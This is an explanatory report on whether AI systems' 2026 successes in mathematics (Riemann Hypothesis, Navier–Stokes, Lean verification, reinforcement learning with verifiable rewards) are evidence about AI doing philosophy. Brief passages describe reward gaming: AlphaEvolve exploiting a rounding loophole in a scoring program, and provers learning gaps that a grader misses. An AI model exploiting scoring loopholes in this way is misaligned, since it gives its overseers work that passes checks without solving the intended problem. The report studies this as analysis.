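# Whether AI success in mathematics predicts success in philosophy

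## The question and the terms it needs

In 2026 AI systems began to solve famous open problems in mathematics, and philosophers and AI researchers began to ask whether they would have similar success in philosophy. In May OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. In September the company released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers open since 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recounts these results and cautions that the kind of intelligence they required may not reach far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding.

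Philosophy has no comparable record. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026), a researcher in both AI and philosophy, expects AI to drive much philosophical work. He grants, however, that no case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem has yet been well documented. The mathematical record therefore has to serve as indirect evidence, and people disagree about what it is evidence of.

Two people who know all of this can still answer the question differently. One reasons that mathematicians and philosophers both work mostly by thinking, so a system that can solve a problem that mathematicians couldn't solve for 167 years should eventually be able to settle the question of free will. The other points out that independent mathematicians could check the Riemann proof within a day of its release, whereas nobody has a comparable way to check an answer about free will. Both have the facts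 right, but they disagree about which feature of mathematics made it possible for AI to succeed there, and whether philosophy shares it.

### Thinking, proving and checking

Something is knowable a priori if a person can know it by thinking, without observation or experiment. If Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Carol, then Ann is taller than Carol, and anyone who understands the words can see this without measuring anybody. But somebody has to look to establish that Kevin Durant is taller than LeBron James. This contrast comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge*. Knowledge can be a priori even if a person needs experience to learn the words or grasp the concepts.

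Moser (2011) notes in *A priori* that mathematical truths are the standard examples of a priori truths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of candidates includes both "2 + 2 = 4" and "It is wrong to punish the innocent". A person might believe the claim about punishment on reflection, then give it up after imagining a case in which punishing one innocent man stops a gang from punishing him and many others. An a priori claim therefore need not be certain, and calling a claim a priori does not provide a method for settling disputes about it.

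Mathematicians establish results by proof, a chain of steps that each follow from definitions, axioms or earlier results. For example, the sum of two even numbers is even because the numbers can be written as 2a and 2b, and their sum is 2(a + b), which is even. People make mistakes when they read longer proofs, and even someone who has worked through a proof carefully can no longer be justified in trusting it after experts say it probably contains an error.

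A formal verifier, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by stated rules, removes most of that worry. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares such a program to a tireless proofreader. The most important one for this report is Lean. It accepts the proof about even numbers when the proof is written in Lean's own language, but reports an error if the conclusion is changed to "odd".

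The following sections call an answer checkable if competent people can settle whether it is correct by a procedure they all accept. That procedure can be running a verifier or doing simple arithmetic, such as multiplying 7 by 13 to check that they are factors of 91. Such procedures can be quick. When news of the Riemann proof broke, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard called it a historic milestone "if it fully checks out", according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians reported that several Lean proof-checkers had accepted all 17 million lines.

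A verifier certifies only that the statement in the code follows from the rules. A person still has to judge whether the code states what the mathematicians meant. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge led a team that compared OpenAI's written proof for Navier–Stokes with the Lean version and found that they did not correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but not the one in the paper. This is a mild problem for a theorem about fluids, because everyone agrees what the theorem should say, but it would be much worse for a theorem about justice, where people disagree about that.

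### Intuitions, imagined cases and conceptual questions

Philosophers rely heavily on intuitions. An intuition here is a judgement that something is so, made without working through an argument for it. For example, it seems obvious that a cone-shaped pile of a thousand beans is a heap, and that taking one bean from a heap leaves a heap. But if both are true, we could take the beans away one at a time and still have a heap when none were left, so at least one of these intuitions must be wrong.

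A thought experiment is an imagined case used to test a general claim. One such claim is that knowledge is justified true belief. To test it, we can imagine a woman who glances at a clock she has always found reliable, not knowing that it stopped exactly twelve hours ago, and believes that it is three o'clock. Her belief is true and she has a good reason for it, but it seems wrong to say that she knows the time. Cases like this, called Gettier cases after the philosopher Edmund Gettier, have led most philosophers to reject the claim.

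Carlsmith (2026), in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, describes the wider procedure. A philosopher proposes an analysis of knowledge or a theory of right action, applies it to unusual cases, and compares the results with intuition. Intuitions carry limited weight, and a simple and attractive principle can sometimes override one. The philosopher adjusts the principles and the judgements about cases until they fit together, a state called reflective equilibrium. Two careful people can reach different equilibria.

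Sometimes a problem arises because people have run together different meanings of a word, and conceptual clarification helps by separating them. Under approval voting, for example, each voter may vote for as many candidates as she approves of, and defenders of the system praise it for letting people vote honestly. Suppose Alice slightly prefers A to B and hates C. If she is sure that C will lose, she may vote for A alone. Her vote is honest in the sense that it misreports no preference, but less than honest in the sense that it doesn't show she likes B nearly as much as A. The claim that approval voting is honest is therefore two claims, one for each sense of "honest".

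The most useful term for this comparison is "conceptual question", which *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines as a question with no realistically accessible true answer to check against and no widely accepted method for resolving it. People can still make progress on such questions by debating arguments. Whether humans have free will is a conceptual question. The paper gives the truth of the Riemann Hypothesis as an example of a question that is not conceptual. Nobody had a proof in 2025, but difficulty doesn't make a question conceptual, and everyone already agreed on what would settle this one.

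Many subjects involve both kinds of question. Voting theory, for example, includes the mathematical question of whether a set of axioms contains a contradiction and the conceptual question of whether those axioms capture what people mean by a fair vote.

### Five tasks

"Good at philosophy" covers several skills, and AI could acquire some of them well before others. The sections that follow cover five. A short argument from the same dataset helps to tell them apart. It is meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers since David Hume have thought impossible. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

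1. Checking inferences. Does the conclusion follow from the premises? It does, and a formal verifier could confirm it. Checking a mathematical proof is nearly the same activity.
2. Producing arguments. Somebody had to think of Aunt Dahlia. The search for a proof is a close counterpart wherever the philosopher argues by strict deduction. Many philosophical arguments only lend their conclusions some support, and there the likeness is looser.
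3. Weighing arguments. One objection to the argument is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Another places the hidden "ought" in the second premise. How much damage does each do? Mathematicians weigh evidence of a sort when they guess whether an unproved conjecture is true, but once they have a valid proof, nothing on the other side can outweigh it.
4. Judging premises. Is "all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true" a plain statement of fact, or a moral claim in disguise? And is it true? Mathematicians do sometimes argue about axioms. Most of the time they take them as given and get on with the work.
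5. Finding fruitful questions and concepts. Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" was once a new thing to ask about. Mathematicians also pose conjectures and invent definitions, so a counterpart exists, but it is a partial one.

Checking inferences therefore has a close counterpart in mathematics, and so does producing arguments, with the reservation about deduction. The two professions differ on the fifth task. Crooked Timber's *On the demise of Contemporary Professional Mathematics* (2026) notes that professional philosophy has no list of open questions that its members treat as important, so an AI company could not work through one as it might in mathematics. Laas, in *filosoofia automatiseerimisest*, a radio commentary in Estonian, says that solving problems has only ever been a part of philosophy and that creating them has mattered just as much.

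A model can judge an argument's validity correctly and misjudge an objection to it in the same answer. Three of the people who built the dataset scored the objections to the Aunt Dahlia argument from 0 to 1. They gave the objection to the first premise overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because reporting that someone believes a moral claim is not the same as making one. They gave the objection to the second premise 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, correctly said that the argument was valid but gave the objection to the first premise 0.9 for strength. Newer models may well do better on this example, so it illustrates the distinction but is little evidence about the current state of AI.

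*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) presents a prototype called Pensatura that builds this distinction into software. It records an argument's premises separately from the claim that they support its conclusion, and uses Lean to check formalised arguments. Lean can help check whether the premises support the conclusion, but it can't determine whether we should believe the premises.

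### Three claims that people run together

Someone who predicts that AI will succeed in philosophy might mean that it will write philosophy that experts rate highly, that it will reach true answers, or that people will be able to tell that it has reached them. These are the claims about quality, truth and recognition, respectively.

A philosophy paper's quality does not guarantee that its conclusion is true. Philosophers regularly admire papers that contradict each other, and at least one of each pair must have a false conclusion, so admiration cannot be a reliable sign of truth. Cooper and colleagues see an advantage in separating quality from truth, because they hold that people can rate arguments with less controversy than conclusions. They point out that both sides of many unsettled debates agree that the same arguments are important.

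Much of the current discussion is only about whether AI-written philosophy papers are good enough to publish. The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg has written that a person can now use AI, with a little guidance, to produce in a few hours the kind of paper that makes up 95% of what philosophers publish. News For Wombats' *Philosophy and the robot overlords* (2026) quotes the remark and calls it hyperbole. Strohmaier describes AI writing as often atrocious without heavy revision.

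In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog distinguishes how well AI does philosophy from whether it can find the truth. The blogger ranks the quality of current models' philosophy above that of most undergraduates and below that of PhD students, and gives roughly 60% odds that people could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions. The blogger also allows that the ideal follower of Kant may reason neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian, in which case AI could keep getting better at philosophy and still need not converge on any one view.

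Recognizing a correct philosophical answer is a further step beyond reaching it. An AI system might hold the correct view of free will while its readers had no way to tell that view from its well-argued rivals. Leiter Reports (2026) published a blunt statement of the pessimistic view that every significant philosophical subject has seen credible disagreement for millennia and that these disagreements will never produce a "pile of truths".

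In mathematics the claims about truth and recognition are nearly the same, because a proof that passes the check is both correct and known to be correct. Mathematicians may be able to judge a proof's quality only later. They accepted that the steps of the Riemann proof were valid while it was still too long and too rough for anyone to say whether it contained valuable new ideas. Philosophers, by contrast, can usually tell that a paper is good long before they can tell whether it is right, if they ever can.

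### What "predicts" means

To say that success in mathematics predicts success in philosophy is to say that the first should raise one's estimate of the second. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let H be the hypothesis that AI will soon reach expert level in philosophy, and let E be the evidence, AI's success in mathematics. Then

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

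Here P(H) is the prior, the probability that a person gave to H before considering the evidence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the prior is 0.4, and that success in mathematics had a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.6 if H is false. Then in 40 of 100 possible worlds, AI soon reaches expert level in philosophy, and in 36 of those 40 it also succeeds in mathematics. In the other 60 it does not reach that level in philosophy, but it still succeeds in mathematics in 36 of them. AI therefore succeeds in mathematics in 72 worlds, and H is true in half of those, so learning of that success raises the person's estimate of H from 0.4 to 0.5.

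If one number changes, so that success in mathematics has a probability of 0.9 whether or not H is true, success occurs in 36 of the 40 worlds where H is true and 54 of the 60 where it is false. H is then true in 36 of the 90 worlds with success, so the estimate stays at 0.4, however impressive the theorems are. If the probability of success without philosophical ability were only 0.3, the estimate would rise to about 0.67.

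The dispute is mostly about how likely AI was to succeed in mathematics without the abilities that philosophy needs. Someone who thinks deep theorems demand general reasoning ability will consider this unlikely, while someone who mostly credits training on problems that a program can mark right or wrong will consider it likely. The answer may vary with the task, since success in mathematics could be strong evidence about AI's ability to check inferences but almost none about its ability to judge premises. It also depends on which of the three claims H stands for. "Expert level" here refers to quality.

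Two positions dominate the debate. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* draws the first from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. It holds that philosophy is a science that differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. On this view, AI that can automate the natural and formal sciences, including mathematics, could also automate philosophy.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about the nature of philosophy for many years, thinks that people understand the methods of science much better than those of philosophy, and that the two sets of methods do not look very similar. He is therefore suspicious of the idea that the same AI methods would happen to work equally well in both fields.

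## What AI systems have done in mathematics and how they were trained

### The record as of December 2026

FrontierMath is a collection of hard problems that the research organisation Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of them. Epoch corrected the problem set between the two results, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of the increase.

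AI can get nearly full marks on very hard problems that experts have already solved, such as the Tier 4 problems, and still fail on most of those they haven't. In a run with a fixed budget, it solved only 2 of the 68 open problems in another collection, the FrontierMath Erdős set. The famous results of 2026 are compatible with this, because the companies behind them tried a great many problems and sometimes spent millions of dollars on one.

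In February, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In May, an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had assumed for nearly 80 years that square grids were the best arrangement, but the model found an infinite family of better ones, according to PixelMind AI's *OpenAI's Reasoning Model Disproves an 80-Year-Old Erdős Conjecture Using Number Theory* (2026). In August, OpenAI published ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts who reviewed the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them, although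 OpenAI had said there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize question is whether a fluid that starts out flowing smoothly always stays smooth. The alternative is a blowup, in which the speed in the equations becomes infinite within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a blowup can happen. About 10,000 copies of an AI model produced the proof, working as agents that sent each other messages. The proof relies on an outside force that pushes the fluid, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains. The official problem statement allows such a force, but the version without one remained open.

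Three days after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review. The physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News (*AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*) that he didn't think any person had completely verified the 166-page paper. People also disputed how much the agents had found for themselves. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related equations with Alpöge, questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on their drafts, which OpenAI denied. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a blowup with no outside force. They posted the paper but withheld a file of numerical data that a key step depends on, and nobody can fully check the result without it.

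On October 6 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which it sorted into 372 families of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, or roughly eleven for each family of results. Some of the results are only partial solutions. The average result took about as much computing as running ChatGPT Pro for three hours, which is very little for a research paper.

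OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction on which the other two depended, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting what some papers claimed. The three withdrawals are a minimum for the number of faulty papers and shouldn't be read as an error rate. OpenAI found these problems in its own audit, and a company representative said that about half of the results were released without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Outside experts have looked at few of them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and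 only one had a Lean verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

The Riemann Hypothesis has much stronger support. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled out both possibilities. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that number theorists had vetted, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. The Clay Institute has not yet decided whether to award the prize, because it wrote the rules "in a pre-AI era", according to its president, quoted in International Business Times Australia's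 *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

OpenAI also announced in October that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical foundation. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem. Five physicists compared the roughly one million lines of Lean code with the problem and said on November 10 that they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they did not claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page prose proof, which OpenAI had not yet shared.

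Several claims about the limits of computation are less settled, and Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) still described them as claims on December 3. OpenAI says it has refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logical puzzles. The Lean version of the proof establishes a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough for the refutation. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the two computer scientists who formulated the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review. On November 23, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs of a 1979 conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, which implies that some easily defined expressions cannot be calculated efficiently using arithmetic. Three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's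 proof, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

A day later OpenAI claimed to have found the exact limit on how fast any method can multiply large matrices (grids of numbers). The paper's theorem allows methods that use division, but the Lean code leaves them out, as *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) points out.

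### One step of training

Companies first train a language model to predict text, which exposes it to a lot of mathematics. Many then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program marks the model's attempts at a problem as right or wrong and the training procedure makes the correct ones more likely.

Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at a problem whose answer is 91. A program compares each final answer with 91 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Two attempts are correct, so the mean reward is 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25. The standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards typically lie from their mean, is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A common method, called group relative policy optimisation, subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation to get a weight for each attempt:

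- for each correct attempt, (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73
- for each wrong attempt, (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58

The procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the text of the two correct attempts more probable and the text of the six wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the weights. Over many thousands of problems, habits that tend to lead to correct answers, such as trying small cases or rechecking a calculation, become more common.

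Each attempt's weight depends on how it compares with the others in its group. If only one of the eight had been correct, its weight would have been +2.65, so a rare success gets more weight than a common one. If all eight had failed, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model solves only some of the time.

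This calculation uses nothing specific to mathematics, so it would work just as well on poems or legal briefs if someone could supply the eight rewards.

### Where the rewards come from

The easiest way to produce a reward for training is to check the model's final answer against a known one. But an attempt that reaches the right answer through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as a correct derivation. The method also can't be applied to a problem such as "prove that there are infinitely many primes", where the question states the conclusion and all the difficulty lies in the argument.

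A formal verifier solves both problems. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, announced in 2024, around a verifier called Lean. A language model first translated a large number of problems from ordinary language into Lean statements. AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove each statement one step at a time. After every step, Lean either reported an error or listed what remained to be shown, and AlphaProof searched through possible continuations much as a chess program searches through moves. When Lean accepted a complete proof, the training procedure reinforced the choices that had led to it, so nobody had to supply solutions. The translations didn't have to be accurate, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can practise on. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after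 people had translated them into Lean by hand.

Lean can be trusted to check proofs because a small piece of code called the kernel does the final checking, using basic logical axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Unlike a language model, the kernel follows strict rules, so the worry about one AI checking another's work mostly doesn't apply.

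In some problems, the goal is to find an object, such as an arrangement of points or a fast algorithm, and a program can score each candidate. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, searches for candidates with high scores. A person writes the scoring program. A language model proposes changes to code that generates candidates, the program scores the results, and AlphaEvolve keeps the better versions of the code as starting points for further changes. The language model itself doesn't change during the search. The schoolbook way of multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

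A score can show that one candidate is better than another, but usually not that it is the best possible. Eurasia Review gives an example from before the current wave of AI. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the data could check the length. Researchers needed another fourteen months, and the equivalent of about 85 years of computing on one machine, to show that no shorter route existed.

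Scoring programs also have loopholes. When Terence Tao and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on a geometry problem requiring equal distances between points, their scoring program allowed for tiny rounding errors. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, so the program counted the distances as equal. The researchers noticed because they knew what problem they had meant to pose.

The last source is a learned grader, a model trained to mark proofs written in ordinary language. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described one in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). Experts scored a sample of proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor gaps and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. DeepSeek trained the grader to predict these scores and describe the faults it found. A grader can give the right score but cite a fault that isn't there, so DeepSeek also trained a model to check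 whether the cited faults were real. DeepSeek then trained a prover to write proofs that the grader would score highly, and rewarded it further for assessing its own proofs accurately. As the prover improved, its proofs became harder to mark, so DeepSeek had the grader examine each new proof many times and used the combined verdicts as further training data.

If the grader misses a certain kind of gap, training will make proofs with that gap more common. In mathematics, people can detect this by having an expert work through a suspicious proof or by translating it into Lean. The grader substitutes for these checks because they take more work, and the developer can measure its accuracy against them.

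### When nobody can assign the rewards

If the problem whose answer is 91 were replaced with the question of whether humans have free will, a model could easily write eight essays. But there is no answer key, verifier or scoring program to supply the eight rewards that the formula for the weights needs.

Suppose the developer asks two philosophers instead. One thinks the only good essays are two that defend free will, and the other thinks the only good ones are two that deny it. Averaging their verdicts gives four essays a reward of 0.5 and the other four a reward of 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.25, so the weights are +1 and −1. Training will make the model more likely to defend free will and more likely to deny it, because it is learning to write what one of the two philosophers approves of. That may be a useful skill, but the arithmetic would be the same if the rewards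 depended on whether the essays were true, so the developer couldn't tell from the training run whether the model was learning to write true essays or approved ones.

It might help to ask the philosophers to score arguments instead of conclusions, as Cooper and colleagues did when they had people rate objections. A learned grader trained on such scores is the most promising of the four sources for philosophy, and it could well produce a model that argues better. But the grader's errors would be harder to detect than those of DeepSeek's grader, because mathematicians have an independent way to discover when a proof has been misjudged. If a philosophy grader gives too much credit to a certain style of objection, only more philosophers can check it, and some of them may like that style too.

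### How much of the work the verifiers did

A popular explanation of AI's success in mathematics is that models generate huge numbers of guesses and a verifier rejects the bad ones. If that were the whole explanation, this success would be very weak evidence about how well AI will do in philosophy, which has no such verifier.

The explanation fits AlphaProof quite well, but results a year later cast doubt on it. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary prose without using Lean.

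The Navier–Stokes timeline also counts against it. In OpenAI's account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the agents arrived at their resolution about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages about the problem in all, so they had plenty of opportunity to criticise each other's arguments, but the formal check came after the discovery. Hansen's team also found that the Lean code doesn't match the paper, and OpenAI told Hindustan Times that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If they did, Lean has certified only one of them, and human readers still have to check the prose proof.

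The 722 manuscripts are better evidence. The Indian Express, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly all of the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. If most of the papers hold up and the model wasn't running a verifier along the way, it must often be able to distinguish valid steps from invalid ones without a program to check them. But the model built two more papers on the argument containing the sign error, whereas a person or a verifier checking that argument line by line would have stopped at the error.

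Lean mattered far more for the Riemann Hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how Alpöge steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood, after which Claude "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. He admits that he is not yet an expert in those parts of the argument. Without a verifier, nobody would have had much reason to believe him. A user of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 proved a conjecture in quantum computing that Scott Aaronson had helped to formulate. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Aaronson, too, doesn't fully understand the proof, but he considers it correct. He had a Lean version and an explanation from leading researchers to rely on.

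Verifiers have done much to convince people that proofs are correct, especially proofs too long to read, though models have arguably found many proofs without them. Checkable answers may still have been important, because a model that writes a proof without Lean may have spent months in training on problems that a program could mark.

Developers haven't disclosed enough to settle how far this is true. OpenAI's researchers credited their Olympiad result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and to letting the model think for longer. Google said that it had trained its model further on problem-solving and theorem-proving data and had given it a collection of good solutions. OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts with summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing it used and the number of problems it attempted, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math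 problems solved by its unreleased model*. These help to show how the model produced its results, but not what it was rewarded for in training. OpenAI also called the model behind the Erdős result "general-purpose", but that term describes the range of things a model can do, and a model with a wide range could still owe its reasoning ability mostly to training on mathematics and code.

Success without a formal verifier makes mathematics somewhat better evidence about philosophy. AI is less likely to have achieved it by brute search alone, and so less likely to have achieved it without abilities that philosophy needs. The effect is modest, however. In the earlier illustration, AI had a 0.6 probability of succeeding in mathematics if it would not soon reach expert level in philosophy, and its success in mathematics raised the probability that it would soon reach that level from 0.4 to 0.5.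 Someone who lowers the 0.6 to 0.5 because of prose proofs would get about 0.55 instead. A larger change would require evidence that the models had learned to judge arguments without extensive practice on problems with checkable answers. Transfer experiments, in which researchers train a model on one subject and test it on another, would test this more directly than new theorems do.

The evidence is also more relevant to some of the five tasks than to others. To write a correct forty-page proof in prose, a model has to construct a long argument and keep track of whether each step follows, and both skills should be useful in philosophy. The model has had much less practice at judging premises, because mathematicians had already fixed the axioms.

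## Conjectures, definitions and taste in AI mathematics

Every famous AI result of 2026 answered a question that people had already asked. Mathematicians also have to decide which questions to ask and which concepts to use. Lean can't help them with that, because it accepts any well-formed definition and any valid proof, whether or not they are worth studying.

Philosophers are in this position most of the time, so success with conjectures and definitions would be better evidence about philosophy than another solved problem. Suppose the probability that AI soon invents a definition that reorganises a field of mathematics is 0.3 if AI will soon reach expert level in philosophy and 0.05 if it won't. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts with a 0.4 probability that AI will soon reach that level should move to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.03) = 0.8 after seeing such a definition, but should only drop to about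 0.33 after seeing none. These numbers are invented, but seeing a definition will change the estimate more than seeing none whenever such definitions are rare even for systems that are good at philosophy.

### What mathematicians mean by taste

Tao, in *What is good mathematics?* (2007), lists more than twenty kinds of good mathematics, including good taste, which he explains as choosing research goals that are interesting in themselves and affect important topics. His main example starts with van der Waerden's theorem, which says that if you colour every whole number using a fixed number of colours, some colour will contain evenly spaced runs, such as 5, 9, 13, 17, of any length. Van der Waerden's proof gave very weak estimates of how far you would have to look to find a run of a given length. Tao credits Paul Erdős and Pál Turán with the taste to pursue better estimates, which led them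 to conjecture that any set containing a positive fraction of the whole numbers has such runs.

Endre Szemerédi eventually proved this. Hillel Furstenberg then looked for a completely different proof, and found one by connecting the theorem to ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He and others used the connection to prove many further theorems, some of which still have no elementary proof. An AI company counting solved problems would not have counted Furstenberg's proof, because the theorem had already been proved.

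The topologist William Thurston argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics, and that the usual picture of definitions, theorems and proofs doesn't explain where the questions come from. He described people who print out the first 10,000 primes and then discover that they didn't really want the list.

As a young man, William Thurston proved many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field. Plenty of interesting questions remained, but his papers were hard to learn from and people thought he was leaving little for others to prove. Later he conjectured that all three-dimensional spaces of a certain kind have a particular geometric structure. This geometrization conjecture went against thirty years of trends in topology,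 and topologists needed time just to understand what it meant and why it was relevant.

Thurston was partly defending himself, because Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his geometrization work as an example in a paper critical of speculative mathematics. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) says people often forget this context. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn complained that he had steered the discussion away from honesty about what has been proved. One can agree with them and still accept that a proof doesn't show that its theorem was worth proving. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) suggests that proof became so dominant because it was the only way to check intuitions on a large scale.

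### A definition worked through

Thurston mentions "group" as a name that replaced a clumsy phrase about systems of substitutions. Six turns bring a regular hexagon back onto itself (0°, 60°, 120° and so on up to 300°), and one of these turns followed by another is always one of the six. Similarly, multiplying any two of the numbers 1 to 6 and keeping only the remainder after dividing by 7 always gives one of those six numbers. For example, 3 × 5 = 15, which leaves 1.

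A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a member, subject to three conditions:

- (ab)c = a(bc) for all members a, b and c.
- Some member changes nothing when combined with others. For the hexagon this is the 0° turn, and for the numbers it is 1.
- Every member has a partner that undoes it. A turn of 300° undoes a turn of 60°, and 5 undoes 3.

Both examples are groups in which the order of combination makes no difference. This is enough to prove that combining any member a with itself six times gives the member that changes nothing. Suppose we combine all six members and call the result P. If we first combine each member with a, we only shuffle the list (for a = 3, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 become 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4), so the result is still P. But it also includes six extra copies of a, so a⁶P = P. Undoing P on both sides shows that a⁶ is the member that changes nothing.

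For the hexagon, this just means that six equal turns add up to a whole number of full turns. For the numbers, it means that 3⁶ = 729 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, which is much less obvious. The same argument works for every prime in place of 7, and gives a theorem that Fermat stated in 1640, long before anyone had defined a group. The two examples also have the same group structure. The powers of 3 leave remainders 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, so multiplying by 3 behaves exactly like turning the hexagon by 60°.

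The condition about undoing is essential. If we multiply the numbers 1 to 5 and take remainders after dividing by 6 instead, no number undoes multiplication by 2, and the powers of 2 alternate between 2 and 4 and never reach 1. Lean would accept a definition that dropped this condition, or one that added a pointless fourth condition. Mathematicians kept this definition because many different things satisfy it and it is strong enough to prove theorems from. They had to judge that for themselves, much as philosophers have to judge whether an analysis of knowledge picks out a concept worth having.

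### Programs that propose and rate questions

Computer programs have proposed conjectures since at least Douglas Lenat's AM in 1976. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) reports that AM and successors such as Graffiti and HR used hand-written rules, often hundreds of them, to decide what was interesting. The taste in these programs was therefore mostly their programmers'. Later researchers used machine learning to find relationships in knot theory, but *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) notes that expert mathematicians judged which ones were significant.

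Software can do part of the filtering. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) describes a system that checks whether a proposed theorem is already in Lean's library and whether a standard automatic prover can prove it. Both checks are useful, but "the digits of 7 to the power 1,000 add up to a multiple of 11" would probably pass them, even though nobody has any reason to wonder whether it is true.

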